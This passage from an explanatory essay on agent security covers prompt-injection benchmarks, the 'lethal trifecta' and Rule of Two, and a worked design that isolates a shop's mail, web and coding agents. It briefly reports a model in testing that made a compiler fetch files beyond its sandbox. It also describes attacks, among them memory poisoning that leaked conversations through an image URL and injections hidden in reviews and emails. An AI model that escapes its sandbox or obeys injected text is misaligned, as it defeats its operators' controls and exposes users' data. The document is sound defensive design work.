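In the browser test without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 23% of scenarios. The attacker succeeded in only 10 of 110 (9%), because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios. The success rate after 200 attempts therefore can't be calculated from the results of ten.

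Even one benchmark can change between reports. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card gives the same model 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. It also puts the best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and most others between 24% and 53%. Anthropic tested its own models without injection probes and does not know which safeguards the other companies had switched on.

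Comparisons within one test are more reliable. The probes cut successful attempts by about 78% against both coding attackers. But the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, and one success is enough to leak a key. A designer who chose a lighter sandbox for computer use because of the 0.07% figure would be relying on 14 scenarios and one kind of attacker.

### Two rules of thumb

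Designers can also look for dangerous combinations of abilities, whatever the domain. The attack on Microsoft's Copilot relied on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes a proposal to forbid this combination while defences against injection are immature.

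Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from 2025, is broader. It limits an agent to at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

The rules apply to typical tasks as follows:

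| Task | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive systems | Can send data or make changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize the week's mail and send the summary to a manager | Yes, strangers' emails | Yes, the mailbox | Yes, sends email |
| Fix a reported bug in an open-source project | Yes, the report | No, if the container holds no keys | Yes, proposes a patch |
| Order the best-reviewed bow tie | Yes, the reviews | Yes, the account and saved card | Yes, places an order |

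Both rules flag the email and shopping tasks. For an email agent, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, narrowing access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The last option barely restricts the email task, because the summary goes only to the manager, and it prevents the agent from sending the mailbox to an attacker. On a strict reading, though, the agent still has all the properties in Meta's rule, because the rule covers the ability to communicate regardless of the recipient.

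For the bow tie, a designer could use one browser session without logins to read the reviews and a second, logged-in session to place the order. If the second session never opens a review, each session has at most two of the properties. Whether this is safe depends on what passes between them. A product number is fairly harmless, but a free-text recommendation can carry Eve's injection into the session with the credit card. When counting each session's properties, the designer therefore has to treat a free-text message as untrusted input too.

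The bug-fixing agent passes both the trifecta test and Meta's rule. Its container has no secrets to steal, but an injected instruction can still put a flaw in the patch, and the flaw can reach live systems once someone merges it. The trifecta doesn't test for sabotage. Meta's rule counts the ability to make changes as one of its properties, but it allows this agent to work unsupervised because the agent has only two of them. The job that later publishes the code has access to sensitive systems and can make changes, so it may pass as well. GitHub's workflow requires human review by default at a point where neither rule would require it.

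### Separate rules or a shared core

Christodorescu and colleagues call for a separate policy language for each type of agent, limited to the actions of one domain and simple enough for a program to analyze. When the user in their GitLab example makes a new request, a program could work out how the new permission would change the agent's total power before granting it. A single language for all domains would have to describe clicks, emails and shell commands in the same terms, even though a word such as "write" means something different in each.

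The Frontier Model Forum makes a milder version of this argument. It says in its brief that assistants, browsing agents and coding agents have substantially different architectures and so need different controls. But most of its advice is organized by layers that all three have: the model, the restrictions around it, the program that runs the loop, and the tools.

Other papers start from what agents have in common. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the program that runs an agent to an operating system's kernel, its tools to system calls and the model's context to memory. They tested four agents similar to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and extend with instructions and code from strangers. One was a version built for security and another ran the agent inside a restricted environment,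 but all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context. The agents also checked access to files at the same privilege level as they processed input, whereas an operating system would separate the two.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* covers more domains. Its 11 attacks include ones on Microsoft's office assistant, OpenAI's browser agent Operator and the coding agents Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The paper classifies all 11 as violations of secure information flow, the rule that data may move only where a policy allows. In one, a document planted an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the Mac app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker by putting them in the address of an invisible image. This pattern is evidence of a core shared across domains, but it is weaker than it appears because the researchers chose the attacks and almost any data theft breaks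 a rule about where data may go.

A recent incident supports the same side. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tested Fable 5.1 in a sandbox but let it submit code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that made the compiler fetch files it should not have been able to reach. Hardy's compiler misused its authority in much the same way decades earlier. Anyone applying Lampson's rule of transitivity, which covers any program that a confined program calls, would have spotted the problem in the design without knowing what the agent was for.

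The comparison with operating systems has limits, and Pirch and colleagues acknowledge some of them. They exclude coding agents from their study because those usually have more tightly controlled environments and privileges, thereby conceding that the domain matters. Their description fits hosted products better than an agent running on a developer's own computer with permission checks disabled. They also note that a skill, a written description of how to do something, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the context, whereas a system call has a defined effect that a kernel can check.

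Their comparison of the model to a user is also a poor guide to design, because an operating system lets users decide what to do with their own files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a hostile program, which does not get that freedom.

Separate policy languages and a common monitor conflict less than they seem to, since the same research group asked for the first in 2025 and argued for the second in 2026. Agents in every domain can share isolation, credentials kept outside the sandbox, a check before each action, and labels. The rules have to differ, because a patch, a purchase and an email have to be checked for different things. An operating system makes the same division between the kernel, which enforces permissions, and somebody who knows the work, who decides what those permissions are.

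Labels are most worth sharing between domains, because a task can start in one and end in another. If the mail system labels a text "external" and the coding tool has no such label, the warning is lost when the text moves to the coding tool.

### A broken checkout

Suppose a customer in Norway emails an online shop to say its checkout rejects her postal code, 0150. The shop's code stores postal codes as numbers, which turns 0150 into 150, and then rejects it for having three digits. An agent has to read the email, look up the Norwegian format on the postal service's public website, correct the code and reply. A single agent doing all this would have the full trifecta, because it would read strangers' text, have access to the shop's private code and be able to send email.

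The shop can instead divide the work. One quarantined model reads mail, another reads the web, and a privileged model coordinates the work. A coding agent works on a copy of the code in a container with no passwords or network access. Ordinary code passes messages between them.

| Crossing | Label | Permitted message | Check | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to coordinator | Private, untrusted | Form field, symptom and country, each from a list the developer wrote | Code rejects any other value | The report is false, or the fault is not on the list |
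| Coordinator to website | Private, untrusted | The country | Code picks the address from an approved list, and the browser has no logins | The site learns which country the shop asked about |
| Web page to coordinator | Public, untrusted | Length from 3 to 10; whether letters are allowed; whether the code may start with zero | Code checks the ranges and compares the answer with past deliveries | The page is wrong, or the reader misreports it |
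| Coordinator to coding agent | Private, untrusted | Field, country and format, inserted in a task description the developer wrote | Code confirms that the message contains no other text | The agent has too little detail to find the fault |
| Coding agent to repository | Private, untrusted | A patch of at most 100 lines in the checkout folder, with a test | Tests run without secrets or network access, then a developer reviews the patch | The reviewer misses a subtle flaw |
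| Shop to customer | Private, trusted | One of three replies that staff wrote | Code takes the recipient from the original email and the status from the release log | The correction does not cover her case |

With eight symptoms, 16 form fields and 250 countries, the message from the mail reader carries at most

log₂ 8 + log₂ 16 + log₂ 250 ≈ 15 bits

An email that asks for the customer database can take over the mail reader, but the reader can send only 15 bits chosen from fixed lists, so it can't pass the request on. The reader should not send the postal code as an integer, because that would drop the leading zero and repeat the bug in the message.

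Under the strict rule for labels, these values would still make the coordinator's context untrusted, so the developer endorses them only for choosing among steps that the coordinator may take anyway. Sending the country to the postal website declassifies a small amount of information, since the country came from a private email. The request reveals at most eight bits and doesn't identify the customer.

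A false report does limited damage. If the form already accepts Norwegian codes, the coding agent finds nothing to correct. If an attacker also falsifies the web page, the agent might make the form accept codes that don't exist, and some parcels would go astray until a developer reversed the change. Checking the format against past deliveries would probably reveal the error, but a shop new to Norway has no past deliveries to check.

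The strict design is most limiting for the message to the coding agent. Three values are enough for this bug, but another customer might write that the checkout fails only after she goes back a page and changes the currency, which no list would contain. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent lost most of its usefulness under the same restriction. The shop could instead let the coding agent read the complaint itself, with the customer's name removed. An injection could then control the agent, but the container has no passwords to steal and no connection through which to send the private code. The agent could still write a bad patch, but the limits on the patch and the developer's review apply whether or not it reads the complaint. This trade-off makes sense for the coding agent because it only produces a draft, but would be reckless for a component that could send the reply.

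Since Git drops the labels, the program that opens the pull request should state in it that an outsider's report led to the change. The reviewer then knows to look for malicious changes as well as ordinary mistakes. A separate job that doesn't involve an agent publishes the correction.

The shop sends the reply last, and only after the release log lists the correction as live, because a sent email can't be recalled. A fixed text will sound stiff, so the shop may prefer to have a model write something friendlier. If that model sees only the customer's email, it has no secrets to reveal, but it could still promise a refund that nobody approved. An attacker can also forge the sender's address and put a link to a fake payment page in the complaint. If the model repeats the link, the shop sends it to the person whose address was forged, who has reason to trust an email from the shop.
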